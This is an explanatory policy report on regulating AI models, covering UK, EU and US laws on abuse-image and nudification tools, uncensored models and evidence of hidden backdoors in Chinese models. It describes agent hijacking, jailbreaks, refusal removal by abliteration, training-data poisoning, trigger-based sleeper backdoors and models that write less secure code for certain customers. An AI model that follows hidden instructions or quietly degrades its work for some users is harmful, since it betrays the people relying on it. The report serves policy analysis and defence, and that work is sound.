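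A better rule would let someone other than the developer submit the model for testing. A tester doesn't need the developer's help once the weights are public or the developer sells access. An American cloud company that wanted to offer Kimi K4 could submit it and pay for the evaluation, and other hosts could rely on the result. Businesses would get the model a few weeks late. Criminals could still download the weights on the first day, so the test would only help keep a dangerous or flawed model off large commercial services.

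Only the developer's own government can reliably require a test before the weights are public. China's draft would require a company to file before publishing a covered model, and officials could ask for biological or cyber test results in that filing. The ministry's spokesperson said that China wanted to work with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI technology. Until Chinese officials ask for those results, American regulators can at best test a Chinese open model early, as they did with Kimi K3, and then decide what American companies may do with it.

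## Banning models and uses built for abuse

Models trained to make sexual images of children are the easiest to justify banning, because a ban would affect almost no lawful users and nobody has to predict what criminals might do with the models. When Britain passed its Crime and Policing Act in April 2026, existing law prohibited the images but not the models, so someone who trained one could legally keep it and sell copies.

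According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The charity also identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is a poor guide to future growth because it implies only 13 videos the year before, but 3,443 videos is a serious problem regardless of the growth rate.

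### The British offence for child abuse image generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. It will also be an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the definition covers downloaded weights, a small add-on file that changes another model's output, and a website that runs a model for customers.

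The words "made or adapted for use" make the offence depend on the model's purpose. A general image model that a user could push into producing an abuse image is outside the offence, because nobody made it for that purpose. An offender who fine-tunes that model on abuse images has adapted it and is liable, but the original developer is not. According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

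Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a model has to prove, as a defence, that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Someone who made or adapted the model can't use this defence, presumably because it's hard to train a model for abuse by accident. The section doesn't specify whose purpose counts, but a court could infer purpose from the training data, the file's name, the sample images that came with it or the seller's advertising.

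A site such as Hugging Face commits no offence by storing a user's model if it didn't know what the model was and removed it promptly on finding out. This gives the site a reason to act on reports, but not to inspect every upload.

The offence was still not in force in late August 2026. Ministers have been bringing the Act into force in stages, and Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) describes regulations of September 2 that start the Act's anti-social behaviour measures in October.

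### Nudification tools

A second British offence has been in force since June 29. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, nobody may make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning fakes that appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence.

Here Parliament did specify how to judge purpose. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. A seller therefore gains little by labelling a nudification tool "for artistic purposes only."

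The wording also covers a seller who changes nothing in the model. A company that advertises an ordinary image editor as a way to undress colleagues in photographs commits the offence because it supplies the editor for that use, even though nobody made it for that purpose. Selling the same editor for use on images of children might fall outside section 72, which requires that somebody made or adapted the tool itself for abuse. Prosecutors would probably have to charge the seller with assisting a crime instead.

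Consent matters only to the defence. A company that sells a tool to adults who want such images of themselves has to prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool without the subject's consent. A hosted service could do this by checking identities. A developer that publishes weights can't check anything after the download, so it would have to rely on the steps it took beforehand.

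### The European ban and American law

The European Union's ban on nudification systems began to apply on December 2, 2026. It adds three provisions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which covers prohibited practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The EU signed the amending regulation that contains them on July 8 and published it on July 24, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

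Under the political agreement summarised in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from creating them. The ban also applies to those who deploy the systems. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. But the rule on safety measures covers much more than nudification apps, because a company with no bad purpose can break it by selling a capable image generator without adequate protection.

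The word "reasonable" is difficult to apply to open-weight models. Regulators will have to decide whether a filter that users can switch off counts as a reasonable safeguard. Leaving sexual images out of the training data seems more likely to qualify, although users can fine-tune the model on such images later. If regulators demanded a safeguard that nobody could remove, they would in effect ban open image models.

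The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 5, so publishing a nudification tool for free does not avoid the ban. But the ban may not cover model weights published on their own, because Article 5 prohibits AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Someone who uploads only weights could argue that they have not put a system on the market, though the operator of a website that runs those weights for customers could not.

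The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main US federal law on fake intimate images, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. If the image is an AI fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Threatening to publish an intimate image, real or fake, is also a crime if the aim is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. Platforms must remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't regulate AI models, so it doesn't require anyone to decide what a model was built for, but it applies only after someone has published an image or threatened to.

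| Rule | What makes the conduct unlawful | State of mind | Protection for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse image generators | Somebody made or adapted the thing for creating the images | Possessors and suppliers can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect; makers can't | Defences for preventing crime and for official bodies; ministers can authorise others |
| UK, nudification tools | Making, adapting or supplying the thing for that use | What a reasonable person would conclude; a defence of taking all reasonable steps | The same defences, but the ministers' power to authorise testers omits this offence |
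| EU, Article 5 | A forbidden purpose, missing safety measures, or forbidden use | A good motive does not excuse missing safety measures | The AI Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market |
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing the image without consent, or threatening to | Knowing publication, with harm or intent to harm for AI fakes of adults; for threats, an aim such as extortion or causing distress | An exception for good-faith disclosure, including for scientific purposes |

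### Testing a model without committing the crime

A law based on capability requires someone to measure that capability. To show that a model can make abuse images of children, a tester has to generate such an image, which is itself a crime in Britain. The House of Lords heard in November 2025 that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for this risk (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A law based on purpose is much easier to apply, because police can often prove purpose from training data and advertisements without generating anything.

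British law provides a defence for anyone who acts to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety researcher might qualify but would have to prove it after being charged, a risk few universities would accept. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets ministers make regulations that protect testers they have authorised. The regulations can set conditions, impose fees and make breaching the conditions punishable by a fine.

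The power has been in force since June 29, but it protects nobody until ministers have made the regulations and approved the tester. An independent researcher who finds a suspicious model therefore can't lawfully examine it under this power right away. This arrangement suits large developers and established charities better than the outsiders who often find problems first.

The list of offences from which ministers can exempt testers includes the one for child abuse image generators and the older offence of creating a fake intimate image, but not the offence of making a nudification tool. A team that fine-tuned a model to see how easily it would become such a tool, as OpenAI did for other dangers before releasing gpt-oss, would have to rely on the general defences or on a reasonable person's view of the circumstances. A court would probably be sympathetic, but ministers could easily remove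 the doubt by adding the offence to the list by regulation.

### Models with their refusals removed

Models with their refusals removed, usually called "uncensored" models, are a harder case because many people use them lawfully. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes several ways to make one. In abliteration, a programmer finds the pattern in a model's internal calculations that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it. Others fine-tune the model on examples of compliance or merge it with a model that is already uncensored. Abliteration required some knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a program called Heretic reduced it to a single command. Before then, people published about 89 new uncensored models a month. In the next four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338.

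To count these models, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms and examined everything that 15 prolific producers had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. For January 2024 to early March 2026, this left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for malicious training. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human ones, so the error rate is unknown. About 57% of the models were derived from Western ones and 38% from Chinese ones, so a ban on Chinese models would leave most of the supply in place.

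Lin, Li and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), mapped the connections between models and trained a program to recognise uncensored ones from a small set of known examples. They found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. These had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, or about 179 million times in total.

This figure is a poor measure of the number of people involved, because one automated system can download the same model hundreds of times. The average is also misleading because downloads were spread very unevenly across models. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.56 million downloads, so the top ten together had at least 25.6 million, or a seventh of the total. The tenth was StarChat-β, a coding assistant from Hugging Face's own researchers, who had found that removing refusals from its training data made it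 more helpful with code. A law against uncensored models would have to either ban StarChat-β or explain why it was different.

People also remove refusals for other lawful reasons. Hugging Face's security team needed a model that would read attack commands, and novelists need one that will write characters who do terrible things. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. Removing refusals doesn't always work completely, either. 10a Labs cites a study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

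Uncensored models also have unlawful users. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve lawful or unlawful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processors at 16% each. These percentages don't measure how many people use the applications or how much harm they do, and one successful fraud tool could do more damage than many abandoned chatbots.

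One GitHub user published an "Advanced Malware Generator" that ran on a popular uncensored model called Dolphin. According to 10a Labs, such programs were malicious because of their instructions, connections to other tools and interface, since their makers had not altered the model further. Dolphin models also powered 30% of the applications in the study. Banning the malware generator would remove a program plainly designed for crime, while banning Dolphin would affect nearly 500 applications, including ordinary chatbots, and the generator's author could switch to another uncensored model in an afternoon.

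### Choosing between purpose and capability

A ban based on a model's purpose spares general models, but developers can hide their purpose. A developer who removes a model's refusals and writes "for research" on the download page may be a researcher or may know that customers will use it for abuse. A ban based on capability avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because it would also cover general models. The ability to write a convincing email, for example, is useful to both office workers and fraudsters. For text models, a capability test can work only where the ability is rare and extremely dangerous, such as detailed help with a biological weapon.

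The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 offers a useful compromise, making it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a hacking offence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the supplier wanted the crime to happen or that the tool had no other use. The offence would cover someone who sells an uncensored model on a criminal forum, but not someone who publishes the same weights for security teams. Belief is hard to prove against an anonymous uploader, but a test based on purpose would have the same problem.

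The European approach of requiring reasonable safety measures suits companies that sell access to image models, because they can control what customers do and can pay a fine. It would be a poor basis for imprisoning individuals, because nobody can yet say with confidence what is reasonable for an open model. It seems better for criminal law to consider only purpose and knowledge, and for regulators to enforce the duty to take precautions.

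### What the download sites prohibit

Download sites often act before a court has to. Hugging Face forbids sexual content involving children or people shown without their consent, and it requires a warning label, "Not-For-All-Audience", on other adult material. Lin and colleagues found this label on 1,916 (16.5%) of the uncensored models they studied. Anyone who accepts the warning can still download the weights, so Hugging Face evidently does not consider the removal of refusals enough reason to take a model down. Accounts do sometimes disappear. After 10a Labs collected its data, one that had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models was gone, though copies remained elsewhere.

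Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, went further in May 2025, when it banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws, including the Take It Down Act. The rule applies whatever the uploader's motive, so it also forbids a harmless model of an actor who has agreed to it. But a moderator can apply it in seconds, without working out the uploader's intent or generating an illegal picture. A private site can reasonably accept some wrongful exclusions, because the people affected lose an upload but don't face prison.

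Venice.ai commissioned a version of Dolphin that reportedly refused only 2.2% of requests, and it charges customers for access. Payment companies could pressure a business like this much as they pressured Civitai, but they don't have that leverage over a hobbyist who gives models away.

### Three invented models

Suppose an offender trains a small add-on for an image model using abuse pictures of one child, then shares it in a private chat group. Once section 72 is in force, the offender will commit the British offence by making the add-on, as will anyone who knowingly keeps a copy. The EU ban is less certain to apply, because privately exchanging weights may not count as putting a system on the market. The police would probably use national laws against the training pictures instead. The Take It Down Act would apply only if someone published an image or threatened to, but other American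 laws prohibit possessing the training pictures.

Suppose a company publishes a general image model for designers, having left sexual images out of the training data and forbidden fake nudes in the licence. Neither British offence applies, because nobody made or supplied the model for abuse. The company probably satisfies the European rule too, though the filtering helps it comply much more than the licence does, because criminals don't obey licences. If it had trained the model on large amounts of pornography and added no protection, it would probably break the European rule as soon as it offered the model as a working system, even though its purpose would be just as innocent. If a customer later fine-tuned either version to undress photographs and sold the result, the customer would be guilty of the British nudification offence.

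The last model is an eight-billion-parameter text model whose refusals a hobbyist has removed with Heretic. It can write a phishing email, a crime novel or a test for a company's spam filter. None of the image laws covers it, although it may help more criminals than the designers' model does. If the hobbyist posts it on Hugging Face with a note about fewer refusals, British prosecutors would struggle to prove that the hobbyist believed it was likely to be used for hacking. They would have a much better case if the hobbyist sold it on a criminals' forum with instructions for writing ransomware, even though the weights would be identical.

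## Proving that a model has hidden flaws

People can usually recognise a model built for abuse from its advertising or training data. A hidden flaw is harder to prove, because the model works normally most of the time and the most likely victim is the business that installed it. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that no public evidence shows any government has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, but it thinks users shouldn't bear the burden of proof. The existing evidence is about models that outsiders can trick too easily, and models that seem to write worse code for some customers than for others.

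### Backdoors, biases, poor security and malware

A deliberate backdoor is one that somebody has trained into the weights. Its trigger could be a phrase, a date or the name of a government agency at the top of a file. If the trigger is an agency's name, a coding model might write flawed software for that agency and sound software for everybody else.

From outside, a bias absorbed from training can look much like a deliberate one. A developer that trains a model to follow Chinese censorship rules may also unintentionally change how it handles related subjects. Such biases can vary by language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese government's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Biases can also differ between copies of a model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models'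 answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 stood out from the mostly Western models in the comparison, but the version on Amazon's cloud service did not. Testers therefore have to record exactly which copy produced a result and who was hosting it.

Poor security means the developer did too little to make the model resist manipulation. This flaw needs no trigger, and a competent tester can usually find it.

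Besides the weights, which are only numbers, a model release usually includes configuration files and sometimes program code, which the user's machine reads or runs. These files can contain malware. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) mentions a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading models, that let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code. Malware in these files is the easiest kind of flaw to prove, because an analyst can point to the instruction and run it on an isolated machine. It is also the easiest to remove. The user can delete the file and keep the weights, so banning the weights would be the wrong remedy.

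Some officials fear that a backdoor could send a company's secrets abroad. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that no solid evidence has ever shown this. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, so a leak would need software that lets the model send email or browse the web. AI agents, which carry out tasks with such tools, have this access, so a backdoor could do far more damage in an agent than in a chatbot on an isolated server.

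### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and later models

In September 2025, CAISI published the best-known security test of Chinese models, which used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results don't depend on anything DeepSeek's hosted service does, such as sending data to China.

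One part of the evaluation measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login credentials.

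Another part measured jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result to a business choosing a model, because the business would be the victim of a hijacking. In a jailbreak, the user is trying to do harm, and anyone with the weights of an open model can remove its refusals anyway.

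Neither result shows that DeepSeek wanted its models to be weak. According to the Manhattan Institute, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights doesn't explain the difference. The institute suggests the weakness against jailbreaks may be deliberate. A simpler explanation is that robustness takes money and effort, which DeepSeek spent on other things. Easy hijacking would also be an odd choice for a saboteur, because any criminal could exploit it, including against Chinese users, and an ordinary test would expose it.

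Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Outsiders with enough hardware can check the results because the weights are public.

A later Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open models, but not as long as the American closed ones. A warning about all Chinese models based on the DeepSeek results would have been wrong about GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of June 2026.

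Passing a test against known attacks is still a weak guarantee. In earlier experiments, CAISI found that an American model that resisted known hijacking attacks did much worse against new ones. Results also depend on how the tester frames a request. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

CAISI's other evaluations provide less evidence about hidden flaws. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship, and its evaluation of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks. The CAISI (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, so a buyer can't tell from it whether DeepSeek has fixed the hijacking problem.

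A government agency also needs political permission to publish its test results. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the president's new testing order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was publishing again by mid-July, but the episode is a reason not to rely on one agency for all the evidence.

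### CrowdStrike's trigger words

The American security company CrowdStrike came closer to looking for a trigger. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. They told the model it was a code-generating assistant, then added a few words about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added words, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

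Another AI model graded the security of every answer from 1 to 5. A person graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, an increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there, also made the code significantly less secure.

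The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers where about 48 would be normal. The worst of 120 versions would probably reach around 25% by luck, even if none of the added words had any effect. The results moved in the same direction for several related subjects, which is better evidence.

A follow-up experiment had a similar result. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, and every attempt had severe flaws. 35% of the sites protected passwords with an insecure method or not at all, and one left its administration page open to anyone. A request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

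R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the code in detail in its reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering, and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights themselves.

### Explanations other than sabotage

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 may show emergent misalignment, in which training a model for one purpose changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Training R1 to treat the Uyghurs as a bad subject might also have made it behave badly whenever a prompt mentions them, including by writing worse code.

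Earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research support this explanation. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 22.8% of R1's code for an industrial control system was flawed, rising to 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. A Chinese saboteur would have little reason to single out the Islamic State, but a model that had learned to associate certain customers with wrongdoing might well write worse code for all of them.

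The wording of a prompt can also change how secure the code is, even without any political bias. *The Language of Security* (2026) cites research suggesting that how a user asks for code can matter as much as which model they use. Any test therefore needs plenty of neutral wordings for comparison, though this effect doesn't explain why politically sensitive words would do more harm than others. The judging model could also have been biased. If R1's code mentions Tibet in a comment or a page title, the judging model might mark it down for that.

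The bias can pass to other models. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed even more extreme effects. But training on another model's answers doesn't always pass on its bias. Semafor reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that its answers acknowledged the Uyghur detention camps, which a DeepSeek model's answers had denied. CTGT, which sells custom models, tested political answers rather than code, so its result is compatible with CrowdStrike's. Together, the results suggest that regulators should test derivatives before including them in a ban based on this kind of bias.

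### Attempts to repeat the finding

At least one attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the user gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a control. gersonkroiz cautions that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment's design and that the people repeating the experiment had no background in security.

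The failure to find a difference is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. gersonkroiz used 20 tasks with five answers each, or 100 answers per trigger. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison of that size would miss the difference about 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 410 answers in each group.

The attempt's grader rated about 85% of R1's code vulnerable even without a trigger, so a trigger could not have raised the rate much. A commenter who read some of the answers agreed that the code was very insecure. CrowdStrike's figure for the same model was 19%. The tasks were different, but such a large gap suggests that the choice of tasks and the definition of "vulnerable" can affect the measured rate far more than any trigger.

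The defence contractor Booz Allen ran a related test on newer models in May 2026, described in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The researchers asked four Chinese models and one American model to build an administration tool, sometimes adding that the customer was a US government agency. They also gave the models government tasks on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government agency | Refusal of sensitive government tasks |
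|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

These results are a poor argument for a country-of-origin ban. All four Chinese companies are subject to the same laws, so the laws alone can't explain a range from no change to 130%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) also points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one.

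The table is also based on few scored answers. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, mainly because the models often refused. Five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer make 1,080 combinations, so there was less than one scored answer per combination on average. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but even 15 answers would be a small basis for the 130% figure. According to the appendix, every Chinese model also refused every China-related task, which contradicts DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%.

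There is also some doubt about what Booz Allen tested. Its report mentions both hosted and local copies, but Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* quotes a representative as saying that the team used the Chinese models online. If a hosting service caused some of the difference, banning the weights would not be the right response.

Booz Allen admits it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Two outside experts disagreed about how much the results show. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to announce an employer such as the FBI. He also said the evidence did not support conclusions about Chinese models as a class. The AI researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He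 also answered the objection about unnatural prompts, noting that a coding agent reads existing files and that a licence notice at the top of one could reveal which agency owns it.

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a later test in which Qwen3-Coder's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. This effect is much smaller than 130%, although the measures may differ. Two results in the same direction make Qwen3-Coder the strongest case so far of a model that writes worse code for Americans, but they don't show why it does.

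### Whether a search can find a backdoor

Anthropic showed in 2024 that such backdoors are possible. It trained models to write normal code unless the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year, in which case they wrote insecure code. Further safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, so a company can't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model has made it safe. Heim cited this work to Fox News as the extreme version of the worry about Chinese models.

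Planting a backdoor may take little access. According to the Manhattan Institute, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant one. The number stayed roughly the same as models grew, but the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish.

This makes it harder to know whom to blame for a backdoor. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so a stranger could plant the documents without the developer's knowledge, in an American model as easily as in a Chinese one. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many hands in different countries, which gives a single actor more chances to introduce a backdoor and makes responsibility harder to trace. A backdoor found in a fine-tuned version of Qwen could have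 come from Alibaba, from a web page or from the person who did the fine-tuning. Investigators could narrow down the source by trying the trigger on Alibaba's original weights.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists backdoors among the things testers can measure. That is true of a backdoor whose trigger is known, but an unknown trigger is very hard to find by trial and error. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10¹² possible sequences, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Testers can do better by guessing what a saboteur would care about, such as the names of agencies and defence contractors, but a careful saboteur would avoid the obvious choices.

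A model's reasoning trace sometimes reveals hidden behaviour. In Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its trace, then wrote the code anyway, with more flaws than usual. But a model need not state its reasons in the trace, so a trace with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the model has no hidden flaws.

Researchers can also compare models internally. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for finding internal features that differ between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. The method found a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and the researchers measured its effect on answers to 30 politically sensitive questions. The method is promising because nobody had to guess a trigger. But censorship affects answers to many ordinary questions,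 whereas a good backdoor would be inactive on almost all text, including the text researchers use for the comparison.

Even a good scanner would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose one catches 90% of models with backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 10 of the 1,000 most popular models had backdoors, it would flag 9 of them and about 50 clean models, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have backdoors. A flag is therefore enough to justify investigating a model but not banning it.

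A clean result can reassure people too much. Suppose investigators put the chance that a particular model has a backdoor at 20%. If this scanner finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6%. But the scanner's 90% detection rate would come from tests on backdoors that researchers had made for practice. If a government built a backdoor to evade scanners, the scanner might catch it only 30% of the time, and a clean result would then lower the chance only to about 16%. A clean result should therefore reassure a buyer worried about careless or amateur poisoning much more than one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

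### How much proof each measure needs

A government should need more proof for measures that would do more harm if it were wrong. A mistaken ban takes a useful model away from everyone, which is worse than a mistaken warning that loses a developer some customers. The levels of proof below are for measures based on what is inside a model, though a government may have other reasons to distrust the developer.

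| Measure | What testers should have to show | Whether they must prove intent |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | A repeatable weakness in a named version that could harm its users | No |
| Procurement bar | A weakness that matters for the work in question, that available alternatives don't share and that a second team has confirmed | No |
| Public ban | A serious hidden flaw that independent teams can reproduce in the original weights and that users can't practically fix | Only to call the model malicious or to extend the ban to the developer's other models |

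CAISI's hijacking results justify a warning against using R1-0528 in agents. The warning should name the version and the kind of use, and the agency should test again when the developer releases a new model. The evidence on Qwen3-Coder supports a more cautious warning that the effect is uncertain and that buyers should check the code the model writes for security flaws, whoever the customer is.

A government needs less evidence to refuse to buy a model than to ban it, because any buyer may choose a safer product. But Booz Allen goes too far in saying that government and critical infrastructure can't use models that "cannot be proven trustworthy". Taken literally, this would also rule out American models, because nobody can prove that any large model is free of backdoors. A fairer rule for the most sensitive systems would require the same tests and training records from every supplier. Chinese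 developers, and some American ones, might fail it because they couldn't or wouldn't provide the records.

The United States has banned software from the general market without proving that it had a hidden flaw. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. As Just Security explains, the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the software worked. But antivirus software has privileged access to the user's machine and needs constant updates from its maker. Downloaded weights don't change unless the user replaces them, so the Kaspersky argument applies much better to a Chinese company's hosted service than to a local copy of the company's model.

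A public ban based on a hidden flaw needs much stronger evidence than any of the studies of Chinese models has produced. Testers would have to show that the apparent flaw didn't come from the wording of the prompt, the judgment of the grader or the influence of the host. If the aim is to protect users from a dangerous defect, they wouldn't have to prove that the developer intended it, just as a regulator can recall a car without showing that the manufacturer made it unsafe on purpose.

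Intent matters when a government wants to call a model malicious or punish its developer. Training records or testimony from employees would be the best evidence of intent. A trigger too specific to arise by accident would show that somebody had planted it, though not who. The case against the developer would be stronger if the same trigger worked in several models it had trained separately, or if the backdoor sent stolen data to a server the developer controlled.

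An agency that found a working trigger would have to be careful about publishing it, because attackers could use it against anyone still running the model. It could share the trigger in confidence with independent testers, suspend the model for a few weeks while large hosts removed it, and then publish. Officials shouldn't make the ban permanent on evidence that stays secret, because outsiders couldn't check whether the flaw was real.

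Qwen3-Coder would be a good first model to test because its suspected trigger is already public. A tester could download the weights and generate several hundred answers for each customer group, including neutral customers for comparison, then use a grader that can't see who the customer is. The results would show whether the effect is large enough to matter to a buyer, but not what Alibaba intended.

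## Banning a named developer

A government that distrusts a developer can stop buying its products without proving that any of its models has a hidden flaw. The United States did this to DeepSeek in 2026 with Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which keeps the company's products out of civilian federal agencies. Most of the reasons for the order concern the company's app and servers, but it also covers weights that never connect to the company again after they are downloaded. Any similar ban on an open-weight developer is likely to share this weakness.

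### How the order against DeepSeek came about

The Department of Homeland Security acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the Act a year after the department told agencies to stop using Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies who look for risky suppliers. People inside or outside government can refer a supplier to the council, which weighs public and non-public evidence, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

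The council only makes recommendations. The homeland security secretary decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies. Each can adopt, change or decline a recommendation, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The council doesn't publish its recommendations, but it notifies the affected company, which has 30 days to respond unless it gets an extension. Officials may act as soon as that period ends, whether or not the response persuades them.

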